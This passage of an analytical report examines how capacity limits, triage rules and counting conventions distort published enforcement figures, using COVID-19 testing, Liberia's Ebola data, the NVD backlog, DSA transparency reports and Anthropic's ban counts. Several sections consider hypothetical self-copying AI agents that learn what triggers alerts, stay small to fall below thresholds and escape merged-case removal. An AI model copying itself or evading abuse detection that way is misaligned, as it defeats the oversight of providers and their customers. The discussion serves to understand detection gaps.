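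The same distortion hid a statistically significant decline during the lockdowns, which appeared in the corrected figures but not in the raw counts. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) point out in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices* that most methods for estimating how fast a disease spreads assume that the share of cases detected stays constant. A government that relied on such a method in March 2020 would have overestimated how fast the disease was spreading before lockdown. It would also have given lockdown too much credit for the slowdown that followed, because testing levelled off at about the same time, which alone would have slowed the growth in case counts.

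Delays in testing also distort case counts, even when there are enough tests. If infections double every three days and a result takes nine days to arrive, the epidemic is eight times larger by the time anyone counts the case. *Severe underestimation of COVID-19 case numbers* (Richterich, 2020), a preprint, simulates this effect in a country that tests only people with serious symptoms, a fifth of those infected. Daily reported cases were about 18% of daily infections when the epidemic grew by 1% a day, and about 1% when it grew by 33% a day. In another run, reported cases kept rising for ten days after infections began to fall.

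### Test positivity and the 5% benchmark

Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, corresponds to an abuse team's hit rate. Cases equal tests times positivity, so the growth rate of cases is the growth rate of tests plus the growth rate of positivity. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* corrects for changes in testing by subtracting the growth rate of tests from the growth rate of cases.

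The subtraction works only if cases rise in proportion to tests. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* found that cases rose less than proportionally with tests from week to week and between US states, as one would expect if the extra tests went to people less likely to be infected. From month to month in an average country, cases rose at least in proportion to tests.

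In the summer of 2020, President Trump said US case numbers were up only because the country was testing more. Time (2020) replied that positivity should then have fallen as testing rose, but both had risen over the previous two months. It also questioned a decline in cases that August, because daily tests had dropped at "practically the same rate", from about 820,000 to 710,000. But by Time's own figures, testing fell by 13% while cases fell by at least 19% (four per 100,000 people, from a rate no higher than 20.5), so some of the decline was probably real.

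Judging by positivity instead of case counts can even change which of two moments looks worse. At the July peak the US recorded about 67,000 cases a day, more than twice Savage's 30,000 in April. But positivity had dropped from 20% to about 8%, because laboratories were running more than five times as many tests. In July the US ran around 2,500 tests a day per million people, within the range where Besserve and colleagues found the proportional rule accurate to within a factor of two for US states. Even allowing for an error that large, more people were probably infectious in April.

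In May 2020, one of the World Health Organization's (WHO) criteria for treating an epidemic as under control was that the share of samples testing positive stay below 5% for at least two weeks, with comprehensive surveillance of suspected cases. The reasoning is that a health service that finds 19 uninfected people for every infected one must be testing well beyond the obvious cases.

Positivity depends heavily on who gets tested. Suppose a town tests 500 sick people and finds 50 infected, so positivity is 10%. If a large employer then screens 500 healthy staff and finds no infections, the town's positivity falls to 5% even though the epidemic hasn't changed. Counting rules can also change the figure. In Liberia's 2014 Ebola outbreak, a clinic released a patient as uninfected only after two negative tests at least 72 hours apart, so a count of samples would include more negatives than a count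 of patients. Random sampling avoids the bias caused by who asks for a test. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* examines ways to estimate an epidemic's growth from random samples, including from the amount of virus in them.

### The fall in Liberia

Liberia is also the best test of whether suspicion of a count is justified. By early October 2014, reported new Ebola cases there had been falling for three weeks. WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Update* (2014) called the fall "unlikely to be genuine" and attributed it to overwhelmed responders who could no longer keep accurate records. A week later, WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2014) still described a mismatch between the low official numbers and other reports.

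WHO had good reasons, because treatment units in Montserrado County, which contains the capital, Monrovia, had been turning patients away for lack of beds. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) says that this "effectively capped" admissions in some weeks of August and September, so the admission figures could not show how many people needed a bed. *Analysis of patient data from laboratories during the Ebola virus disease outbreak* (Furuse, Fallah and colleagues, 2017) also describes malfunctioning surveillance and reporting systems, although laboratories kept more systematic records.

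By 29 October, opinion had shifted, and WHO reported that the rise around Monrovia appeared to have halted in mid-September. It said this was possibly a true reduction but wanted more data. According to Reuters (2014), Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's response, said the government was trying to establish whether the national decline was real, a reporting effect or a change in how people sought care. Our World's *Signs of Ebola Decline in Liberia Offer Glimmer of Hope* quotes him as saying, "It appears the trend is real in Liberia," and also mentions fewer burials and more empty sickbeds.

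Two weeks later, Nyenswah and colleagues published three sets of records from Montserrado County, and all three showed a decline. Weekly admissions to treatment units peaked at 255 in late September and fell to about 70 a month later. Laboratories went from testing 100 patients a day to 46. Burial teams and one clinic's crematorium handled 380 bodies in the week of 15 September and 160 in the week of 20 October. The researchers looked for a single error that could have lowered all three counts and found none. They also considered hidden burials, since many families objected to cremation, but a survey that October suggested that secret burials had not become more common.

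The empty beds are the most convincing detail. A shortage of beds can hold admissions flat while an epidemic grows, but by October the county had more than 500 beds, up from fewer than 100, and some were empty. A shortage therefore can't explain the fall in admissions.

Positivity was harder to interpret. It fell from 79% in mid-August to 51% in late October, but admissions and testing were still rising for the first five weeks. Anyone relying on positivity alone might have announced the decline a month early. From late September onwards, testing and positivity fell together. If laboratories had only been rationing scarce tests for the sickest patients, positivity should have risen.

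So WHO seems to have been right that the count was too low but wrong about its direction, at least in Montserrado, which had about half of Liberia's cases. At the end of October, a check of patient databases added 3,792 cases from earlier in the epidemic to the international total in a single report, so a plot of the totals by publication date would have shown a sharp rise that week. But the decline lasted, and in January WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2015) described incidence in Liberia as low. People who know their counts are incomplete can be too quick to dismiss an improvement.

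### From patients to workloads

Abuse teams share the two features that caused most of this trouble. They can't investigate every alert, just as laboratories couldn't test every sick person, and they choose the cases that look worst. A saturated team's removal count therefore follows its staffing, much as case counts followed the supply of tests. Reading the extra removals after a round of hiring as a rise in abuse would repeat the mistake of March 2020, when extra cases found through added testing were read as a rise in infections.

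However, testing capacity grew far faster than an abuse team is likely to. The US went from about 150,000 tests a day in April 2020 to 820,000 in late July. To match that, a team of ten analysts would have to grow to 55 in just over three months. A shortage of investigators, and any plateau it produced, could therefore last much longer than the shortage of tests did.

Another difference from disease is that people who break a provider's rules can find out what triggers an alert and change their behaviour, and a capable AI agent might do so as well. Some Liberian families hid their sick and their dead, but the virus itself behaved the same way whether or not anyone was counting. If offenders adapt, the share of them that a provider flags could fall for reasons with no parallel in the COVID-19 data.

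The biggest difference is that epidemics leave evidence besides test results. Besserve and colleagues could tell a good model of testing from a bad one only because they could compare each model's predictions with recorded deaths, and Nyenswah and colleagues could settle the argument about Monrovia because burial teams kept their own records. Deaths were still an imperfect check on COVID-19. Savage noted that they lag by a few weeks and that some US states counted them only after a positive test, so the death counts depended partly on the tests they were supposed to check. Self-copying AI agents may not leave evidence even that good. Nobody has to record when a copy stops running, and a copy running quietly on a rented machine may do no harm that a victim would notice and report.

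## How triage decides which cases are found

An abuse team with too few hours has to choose which alerts to open, just as laboratories with too few tests had to choose whom to test. The earlier examples assumed that analysts either opened alerts at random or always picked the real offenders. Real teams follow rules, usually several at once, and each rule affects how many removals a provider reports and which offenders stay online. This section uses the same hypothetical team, with ten analysts, 300 case hours and about 200 investigations a week.

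### Four ways to choose

A team can rank alerts by severity, meaning the harm a workload would do if the alert were true. The perfect triage in the earlier calculation ranked them by whether they *were* true. Under severity ranking, a false alarm about an attack on a hospital goes ahead of a well-documented case of spam, so the hit rate can fall. Removals can fall too, because serious cases tend to take longer. If the average case goes from 1.5 hours to three, the team completes 100 investigations instead of 200. Minor offenders stay online, and the severity cutoff for investigation shifts with the number of serious alerts, without anyone deciding to change it. If the team has time for 200 investigations, it opens 50 minor alerts when serious ones take up 150 places and none when they take up all 200.

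A team can also favour the cases that are quickest to prove. Suppose it takes half an hour to confirm a workload that matches a known malicious file, and three hours to work out what a less obvious customer is doing. A team that splits its time evenly completes 300 quick investigations and 50 slow ones. If it drops the slow ones, it completes 600 quick ones in the same time, which is 71% more investigations overall. Removals rise by at least as much, and the hit rate goes up, because an obvious match is rarely wrong. The offenders left running are those doing something new or ambiguous. Managers whose bosses look mainly at the removal count are probably tempted by this rule.

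Some teams close unreviewed alerts after a time limit. If the team is saturated, this hardly changes the number of removals, because reviewers spend the same hours on other alerts. The hit rate may rise slightly, because offenders have abandoned some of the accounts behind old alerts. The limit also keeps the backlog much smaller. The earlier team that received 850 alerts a week had 33,800 waiting after a year, but with a two-week limit it could never have more than 1,700. The limit benefits offenders who set off only one alert, because no later alert brings their case back.

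Merging duplicate alerts is the least controversial triage rule, because it avoids repeated investigations of the same account. Suppose 100 alerts arrive, of which 40 concern a single real offender and 60 concern separate accounts, 12 of them offenders. Without merging, 52 of the 100 alerts are true. With merging, 13 of 61 cases are true, so the hit rate drops from 52% to 21% although the offenders are the same. Removals stay at 13 if the provider counts accounts. Merging also frees the team to do 39 other investigations, which may raise the count later. But merging is dangerous when cases only look like duplicates. Forty copies of a self-copying agent on forty customers' machines might resemble one offender reported forty times. If an analyst removes one copy and closes the merged case, the other 39 keep running.

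### A shorter queue with the same number of offenders

Raising the alert threshold has the largest effect on how much of its abuse problem a provider can see. Detection software typically scores each account on how suspicious it looks and raises an alert when the score is above the threshold. Suppose 400 offending workloads are running at the start of every week, because new ones replace those the team removes. Half score below 40. The team opens alerts in random order and confirms every real offender it investigates.

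| Alert threshold | Alerts a week | True alerts | Investigated | Left in queue | Hit rate | Removals | Offenders still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 25% | 50 | 350 |
| 60 | 300 | 120 | 200 | 100 | 40% | 80 | 320 |
| 80 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% | 60 | 340 |

A manager who raised the threshold from 40 to 80 could truthfully report that the queue was gone, the hit rate had more than doubled and removals were up by a fifth. Half the team's time would also be free. But 340 of the 400 offenders would still be active at the end of the week, compared with 350 before the change.

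The middle row is better than the other two, so raising a threshold isn't always a way of hiding a problem. At a threshold of 40, the team wasted three quarters of its investigations on innocent customers. But queue size, which seemed a good sign of overload, is only reliable while the threshold stays the same, because an empty queue may mean that the software has stopped reporting most of the offenders.

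### Why small, quiet workloads fall below the line

Most of the evidence that makes an account look suspicious, such as traffic, spending and complaints, grows with the account's size. A small workload produces little evidence and resembles those of many innocent customers. If a faint pattern fits 20 offenders and 20,000 ordinary accounts, the team would need 100 weeks to investigate them all and would remove 20. Almost any sensible manager would set the threshold for investigation high enough to exclude that pattern.

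Severity rules have the same effect, because they score each case by itself. A thousand workloads that each do one unit of harm do twice as much damage as five that each do 100, but the five always go first. Computer Weekly quotes a critic who makes a similar complaint about the standard severity scores for software flaws, which rate each flaw separately even though attackers can combine several less severe ones. A newly started copy of a self-copying agent that is not yet attacking anyone would get a low score, whatever it might do later.

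The bias also reinforces itself, because the detection software can't learn from cases that nobody opens, and managers get no figures suggesting that those cases matter.

### A vulnerability database that stopped trying to process everything

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has gone through much of this in public. It's an analogy rather than a case of enforcement, because the database removes nothing and software flaws don't evade its analysts. But outsiders can see every record that arrives, including those nobody processes, which is rarely possible with an abuse team.

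A reported software flaw gets an identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies in each new record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, they read the references, search the web for more, classify the type of weakness, score its severity if nobody else has, and list the affected products in machine-readable form. A second person checks the result. Companies use this information to decide, often automatically, which machines to fix first.

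The trouble started in February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had provided about half of the database's funding in fiscal year 2023, did not renew its support for 2024. A new contract followed in May, and NIST announced it expected to clear the backlog by the end of September.

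About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. The inspectors calculated that NIST would have had to process 6,200 a month to meet its goal. It had not processed more than 5,000 in any month, and even a fully trained team with no other duties would have managed only about 5,300 a month. In a November 2024 update on its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST called its estimate "optimistic" and blamed outside data that it couldn't import efficiently.

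NIST fell further behind in 2025 despite its record output. In its April 2026 announcement, NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records that year, 45% more than in any earlier year. But 48,171 new records arrived, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the inspectors put the backlog at over 27,000 by the end of December.

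Some of the increase may also have come from doing less work on each record. The inspectors found that NIST cut the expected time for each record in May 2025. They also found that in June it began skipping severity scores that others had already supplied, though analysts still duplicated some.

NIST attributes the backlog partly to a 263% increase in submissions between 2020 and 2025, a figure that CISA later repeated. That figure may be a mistake, because a 263% increase to 48,171 would put the 2020 total at about 13,300, but public counts for that year are a little over 18,000. The 2025 total is about 263% *of* that count, which would be an increase of roughly 163%. NIST may be counting submissions differently, and either increase would have been hard to keep up with.

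On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in the NVD. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists the three classes that now get priority: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems and web browsers. NIST reasons that other flaws may badly affect particular systems but generally pose less risk to systems as a whole. It also wants to stabilise the work while it builds automated tools. It accepts that the criteria may miss important flaws, and lets people request enrichment by email.

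In the same announcement, NIST moved every backlogged record published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that a record in this category may be outside the database's scope or may lack priority "due to resource or other concerns". The label therefore covers both records that NIST considers less important and records that it would process if it had the staff, and an outsider can't tell from the total how many there are of each.

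*The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) compared copies of the database's public dashboard from before and after the change. Jericho works on a rival database and has followed the backlog for years. The large "Awaiting Analysis" category disappeared overnight, and its replacement, "Awaiting Enrichment", held very few records. "Not Scheduled" fell from 123,755 records on 15 April to 46,788 by 7 May, mostly in drops of nearly 20,000, and Jericho asked where the other 76,967 had gone.

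The jumps probably have an innocent explanation. NIST had said it would move records it deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches over two weeks, and Jericho had left that category out of the comparison. The jumps look like those batches, although they took about three weeks. Still, a specialist who checked the dashboard almost every day couldn't tell from it whether anyone had done the work.

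In its first two months, the new rule kept thousands of unanalysed records out of the backlog. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 new records between 15 April and 15 June, of which NIST prioritised 8,342 and analysed 6,759. The old policy would have added the remaining 6,682 to the backlog, but the new one added only 1,583 because the other 5,099 were "Not Scheduled". The analysis comes from a company that sells the missing enrichment and so has an interest in the gap looking large.

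Output doesn't seem to have risen much, if at all. Those 6,759 records average about 3,400 a month, close to the 2025 average of 3,500, though Bos left out any older records that analysts finished in the same weeks. The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under two in June. But as Bos points out, the median includes only finished records, so it leaves out any that have waited two months and are still waiting.

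The number of new records in 2026 has since passed the forecasts made that spring. Infosecurity Magazine's April story included a forecast of 70,135 for the year, and the inspectors expected more than 60,000. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) gives a count of over 67,000 by 18 September. Two months later, CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) quoted a figure of 100,000 from the security company VulnCheck. If the two counts are comparable, more than 16,000 records arrived each month between those dates, over three times as many as NIST had processed in any month by the end of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's view that AI-assisted research accounts for most of the increase.

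### Tips about child sexual abuse

US law requires social media companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the tips to police. The centre received 20.5 million tips in 2024, and Meta says it sent more than 13.8 million of them. These figures come from *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (Arab48, 2026), an Arabic news report on the New Mexico attorney general's child safety case against Meta. Meta denies the allegations.

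Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent on the state's task force against internet crimes against children, testified that Meta sends many tips but they are often useless. Another officer, whom Arab48 doesn't name, said that tips to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025. Thousands arrived each month. Many lacked the image, video or text that an investigation needs, and others described behaviour that wasn't a crime. Meta uses AI to find suspicious material, and human reviewers check only part of it before Meta sends it. If nobody at the company has looked at a tip, police may need a warrant to open it, so officers can spend a long time getting through reports that software produced almost instantly.

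The companies effectively set the alert threshold, and the police have to handle the extra reports when it is low. Some officers suspect that companies are over-reporting to comply with a recent law that widened their duties and raised the penalties for failing to report. The centre has no authority to discard unusable tips before passing them on. NIST, by contrast, had the backlog itself and could quickly rewrite its own intake rules.

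The testimony is evidence of overload, but it comes from one side of a lawsuit and doesn't show whether police caught more or fewer offenders. Meta says the Justice Department has praised its fast cooperation, which helped police make arrests. But arrests could rise even in an overloaded system. Sorting extra tips would leave officers less time for cases, as with the abuse team slowed by its own queue, but new staff could more than make up for that while the backlog of genuine tips kept growing. Interpreting yearly arrests would therefore also require figures for staffing, tips and investigations.

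### Does automation remove the ceiling?

One objection is that software can investigate alerts too. Meta has gone further with this than most companies. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's claim that in recent tests its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. These are Meta's own figures, but they are plausible. Software that recognises a known pattern can check a million accounts for it in the time an analyst needs to check one.

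The limit then depends on how many alerts still need a person:

alerts a team can handle = investigations by people ÷ share of alerts that need a person

If software settles 80% of alerts, a team that can investigate 200 cases a week can keep up with 1,000 alerts a week. If software settles 95%, the team can keep up with 4,000, but alerts that doubled every quarter would grow from 200 a week to 4,000 in about thirteen months. The limit disappears only if no alert needs a person, and then the provider has to accept the software's mistakes.

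The cases left for human reviewers are mostly new or disputed. Meta employees said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that people whose posts Meta had wrongly removed found it harder to get help. Some of the teams that would handle such cases had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size. Even a more accurate system can add to their work. If the 13% reduction refers to mistakes per decision, total mistakes rise once the system makes over 15% more decisions than human reviewers did, and some of those mistakes lead to appeals.

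Companies can also prefer slow review. Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told* reports testimony from Meta's longtime head of content policy that leaving some violating posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account. A cloud provider might well be similarly reluctant to shut down a large customer whose machines an agent had broken into.

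Automation also increases the number of alerts. Clubic reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, closed its paid bug-reporting scheme in January because AI-written reports were swamping his team. In ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), a consultant describes AI as "adding noise as well as signal", with more reports that look credible and need checking. If software settles 80% of alerts but triples their number without changing the mix, the team covers only two thirds more than before, instead of five times as much.

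NIST has not decided how far to use AI in its National Vulnerability Database. It asked in August for advice on where AI could ease bottlenecks and which steps should still have human review, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*. In ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*, a security executive argues that the bottleneck has already moved from finding flaws to putting them in context and fixing them.

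A removal count would most likely combine automated removals with removals that need staff review. Automated removals of a known kind of offender would rise and fall with the number of those offenders, so that part of the count would be more informative than before. Known offenders could include a crude self-copying agent whose copies all share the same files. Removals of unfamiliar offenders would still depend on staff hours. If a provider published one total for both, automated removals could make it grow even if removals of unfamiliar offenders had been limited by staff capacity for a year.

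### The case for triage

Teams still have good reason to prioritise alerts rather than open them at random. VulnCheck counted 1,363 flaws known to have been exploited in 2026, about 1.4% of the 100,000. If NIST could enrich 42,000 records a year and chose them at random, it would cover around 570 of those flaws. If it knew in advance which ones mattered, it could cover them all with about 3% of that capacity. Nobody knows this, and some exploitation surely goes unnoticed, but even a mediocre guess should do much better than chance. CISA seems to have come to a similar view about repairs. In June it dropped fixed deadlines for fixing flaws and told organisations to start with those that attackers were exploiting or could reach from the internet, according to Clubic.

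How much triage helps depends on how well the team ranks its cases and whether it follows the ranking. NIST said it had been prioritising known-exploited flaws throughout the backlog, but when the inspectors checked 226 of them against a one-weekday standard that the inspectors had set, NIST had been late with 34%. It now aims to enrich such flaws within one business day. The ranking can also be wrong. Computer Weekly's critic cites a flaw in a product from the networking company F5 that had a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for five months before it was reclassified as a 9.8. Attackers were exploiting it in the meantime.

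The Office of Inspector General also tested whether people agree on severity. Three of its own specialists scored a random sample of flaws, two to each flaw, and gave identical ratings to only 8 out of 69, or 12%. That figure overstates the disagreement, because the rating has eight components, and two people who agreed on each one 77% of the time would match on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST's analysts, unlike the office's specialists, have months of training and a second person who checks their scores. Still, the test suggests that cases close to a cut-off could fall on either side of it depending on who scores them.

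Good triage can reduce harm a great deal and still make the removal count harder to interpret. Suppose the abuse team removes 200 petty offenders a week, each doing one unit of harm. It then starts ranking cases by severity and finds 50 serious offenders a week, each doing 20 units of harm and taking three hours to investigate, which leaves time for 100 petty ones. The team now prevents 1,100 units of harm a week instead of 200, while its published removals fall from 200 to 150.

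## What published enforcement figures count and leave out

Even a team with sensible triage can publish misleading figures, because the provider has to decide what counts as one entry, which period it belongs to and which cases to leave out. Changing any of these conventions can make the published figures jump when nothing else has changed, or hide a real change.

### The same cases counted differently

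In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its Claude models to help train their own. According to TechInformed, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and none of the three companies had publicly responded. If Anthropic banned all of those accounts, it could report about 24,000 removed accounts or three removed operators. The operator count would still be three if each company doubled its accounts.

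What a figure counts matters more for self-copying agents than for most abuse. One person's agent is a single entry in a count of operators or campaigns, whether it has ten copies or ten thousand.

The date a provider assigns to each removal can also change the shape of a series. Suppose alerts point to 200 real offenders in the first quarter, 800 in the second, and 200 in each of the last two, and the team can close 400 cases a quarter. If the provider dates each removal by its alert, the quarterly counts are 200, 800, 200, 200. If it uses the closing date, they are 200, 400, 400, 400. A reader of the second series would think that abuse had doubled in the second quarter and stayed there, when it had quadrupled and then returned to its earlier level in the third. Most providers probably use the closing date because it is easier. With alert dates, the latest quarter looks too low at first,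 and the provider has to keep revising past figures as it closes old cases.

Bundling has much the same effect as a change of unit. If offending accounts rise from 300 to 450 a quarter, but the provider starts merging accounts that share a payment card, at an average of 1.5 accounts per case, it still reports 300 cases. Relabelling can take cases out of a series, as when NIST moved its old backlog into "Not Scheduled". Similarly, a cloud provider might close an account that paid with a stolen card but record it as a billing failure, which leaves it out of the abuse figures.

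### How a median can stay at two days

Response times usually leave out cases that nobody has closed, as the National Vulnerability Database's median did. They can therefore miss the delays expected from an overloaded team, which limits their use as a check on a flat count.

The team of ten analysts in the earlier example can complete 200 investigations a week, or 2,600 a quarter. It opens the newest alerts first and never returns to the ones it misses. Of the alerts it closes, it closes 25% within a day, 55% within two days, 75% within three, 85% within four and the rest on the fifth.

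| Quarter | Alerts received | Alerts closed | Never closed | Median time, closed alerts | Median time, all alerts | Share of all alerts closed within two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0% | 2 days | 2 days | 55% |
| 2 | 3,250 | 2,600 | 20% | 2 days | 3 days | 44% |
| 3 | 4,333 | 2,600 | 40% | 2 days | 4 days | 33% |
| 4 | 6,500 | 2,600 | 60% | 2 days | None | 22% |

The median closing time for all alerts is calculated by ranking unclosed alerts as slower than every closed one. The fourth quarter has no such median because more than half of its alerts never close. A provider that published only the number of closed alerts and their median closing time would report 2,600 alerts and two days in all four quarters, while its total number of alerts grew two and a half times.

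Published response times are most likely to hide a growing backlog when a team opens newer alerts first or lets old ones expire. If the team opened the oldest alert first, its published times would get steadily longer, which would give readers some warning.

### What European law asks hosts to publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced the largest set of public figures on how hosting companies handle abuse. Since 17 February 2024, it has required every provider of "intermediary services", including hosting and cloud services, to publish a report on its content moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, a further regulation introduced standard templates from 1 July 2025, and the first reports to use them came out in February 2026.

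Article 15 of the act sets out what the reports must contain. The Dutch hosting company Worldstream goes through the requirements one by one in its report for 2025:

- orders from public authorities
- notices of illegal content from outsiders, and what the provider did about them
- measures the provider took on its own initiative
- complaints about its decisions
- its use of automated tools

None of these covers how many notices were still open at the end of the year, or how much illegal activity the provider thinks it hosts. The largest platforms and search engines must also describe their moderation teams, but ordinary hosts don't have to, so a reader usually can't work out a host's capacity either.

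Worldstream's report shows how much a host can publish within these rules. The company received 8,265 notices in 2025, covering 58,916 separate items, and acted on 1,642 of the notices. It gives one main reason for each notice it didn't act on. In 2,293 cases the material wasn't on its network, and in 1,108 it was already gone. The remaining notices mostly lacked information or evidence.

Worldstream's 1,642 notices with action and 6,623 without add up to exactly 8,265, so every notice has an outcome. Worldstream doesn't report a backlog, but the totals suggest it had none left when it compiled the figures. This is fairly good evidence against saturation, at least the kind where notices pile up unread. The evidence would be stronger if the report gave the date the last notice closed.

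The company reports a median response time of 48 hours, which it defines as the time between receiving a notice and taking action. The figure therefore covers only the fifth of notices that led to action. If staff had taken a month to reject the others, the median would be the same.

Copyright and trademark complaints make up 61% of the notices. Complaints about network abuse, such as attacks, scanning and malware, make up 18%, and Worldstream acted on 23% of those, or about 354. If actions on network abuse had doubled while copyright actions halved, total actions would have risen only from 1,642 to about 1,660. A reader could spot such a shift because this report breaks outcomes down by category.

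Worldstream also includes a line for recall, the percentage of all violating items that its automated tools found. Recall is close to the share flagged in the identity from the start of this report. A provider that knew its recall could estimate prevalence by dividing the number of violating items its tools found by that percentage. Worldstream enters "N/A" because it doesn't use software to find illegal material.

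### Hosts that wait for complaints

Worldstream says it does no general monitoring of what customers do, and it took no measures on its own initiative in 2025. The network company Akamai (2026) says it doesn't moderate content on its own initiative either. Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) describes two firms that don't monitor customer content and depend on outside reports to detect misuse. It also mentions algorithms that detect possible violations, which seems inconsistent with that description.

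For such hosts, the share of offenders flagged depends almost entirely on whether victims, rights holders or security researchers report them. A self-copying agent running quietly on a rented server might draw no complaints, and would then appear in neither the notice counts nor the removal counts.

Akamai's report shows how much reports can differ even under a common law. It came out in February 2026 but covers only the first half of 2025. Its categories total 13,973 cases. The largest, with 3,381, is for warnings about exposed services, which are security weaknesses that someone might abuse later. The average time to act was five days, which can't be compared with Worldstream's median because a few very slow cases can raise an average without affecting the median. Akamai doesn't say how many cases led to action. For many types of abuse, a tool forwards the complaint to the customer, who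 decides whether to take the content down.

Reports also differ in the periods and places they cover. The *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers all of 2025, but the previous report started on 17 February 2024, when the reporting obligation began. If AWS handled the same number of cases every day, its yearly total would still rise by 14%. Leaseweb, another hosting company, files its reporting templates for the Netherlands and Germany, so abuse that moved to servers elsewhere could disappear from its figures.

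Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of the web, had a much larger jump in copyright reports. Paine writes in *Innovating to address streaming abuse* that reports about websites Cloudflare hosts rose from around 11,000 in the second half of 2024 to 125,000 in the first half of 2025, and the number it acted on rose from 1,000 to 54,000. Cloudflare attributes the increase to its work with large rights holders, which included giving them a direct software channel for reports and telling them which reports were useful. The share of reports that led to action rose from 9% to 43%, so at least some of the extra reports were useful.

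Illegal streaming is unlikely to have grown 54-fold in six months. If there was a similar amount of it in 2024, the 1,000 actions reported for that period covered only about 2% of what a better reporting channel could have found. Anyone who saw only the earlier number could easily have thought the problem was small.

| | Worldstream, 2025 | Akamai, January–June 2025 | Paine on Cloudflare's copyright reports, January–June 2025 |
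|---|---|---|---|
| Notices received | 8,265 | 13,973 | About 125,000 |
| Notices acted on | 1,642 | Not given | 54,000 |
| Time to act | Median of 48 hours | Average of 5 days | Not given |
| Backlog | Not given, apparently none | Not given | Not given |
| Prevalence | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Further action without a notice | None | None | 21,000 accounts closed |

### Anthropic's banned accounts

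AI companies can remove users directly, and Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025, it reported 690,000 bans for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, it reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026).

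| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

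This series rose eightfold in six months. A team limited by analyst hours could hardly have increased its output that much, so software must be making most of these decisions. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, and the published figures don't show whether abuse grew, detection improved or the rules changed. Anthropic also doesn't give the total number of accounts. If that number also grew eightfold, the share it banned stayed the same.

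The appeals rule out mistakes as the explanation for most of the bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, which suggests that the newer bans included more mistakes or that reviewers became more lenient. Even if 10.6% of all bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong, that would be 1.2 million mistakes, leaving more than ten million bans to explain. The true error rate is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

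Another possible explanation is a surge in accounts that software creates and then abandons. People who run such accounts have little reason to appeal bans, so appeals per ban should have dropped sharply, but they barely changed. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since software can file appeals too.

The stated grounds for a ban also changed. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic described bans for violating its Usage Policy. From January 2026, it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If Anthropic started counting bans under these other rules then, that could account for some of the rise to 1.45 million, but it could equally have counted them all along and made the wording more accurate. The change in wording can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million, because the wording was the same in both 2026 editions.

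Anthropic's child safety figures have a clearer break. The totals for the first three periods were 421, 613 and 5,005 "pieces of content" reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The total for the first half of 2026 is 15,079 "reports", and one report can presumably cover several pieces, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Until mid-2025, Anthropic mentioned only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known images. It later added classifiers, which can recognise new images, but it attributes only 2,018 of the 15,079 reports to them and 12,614 to hash matching.

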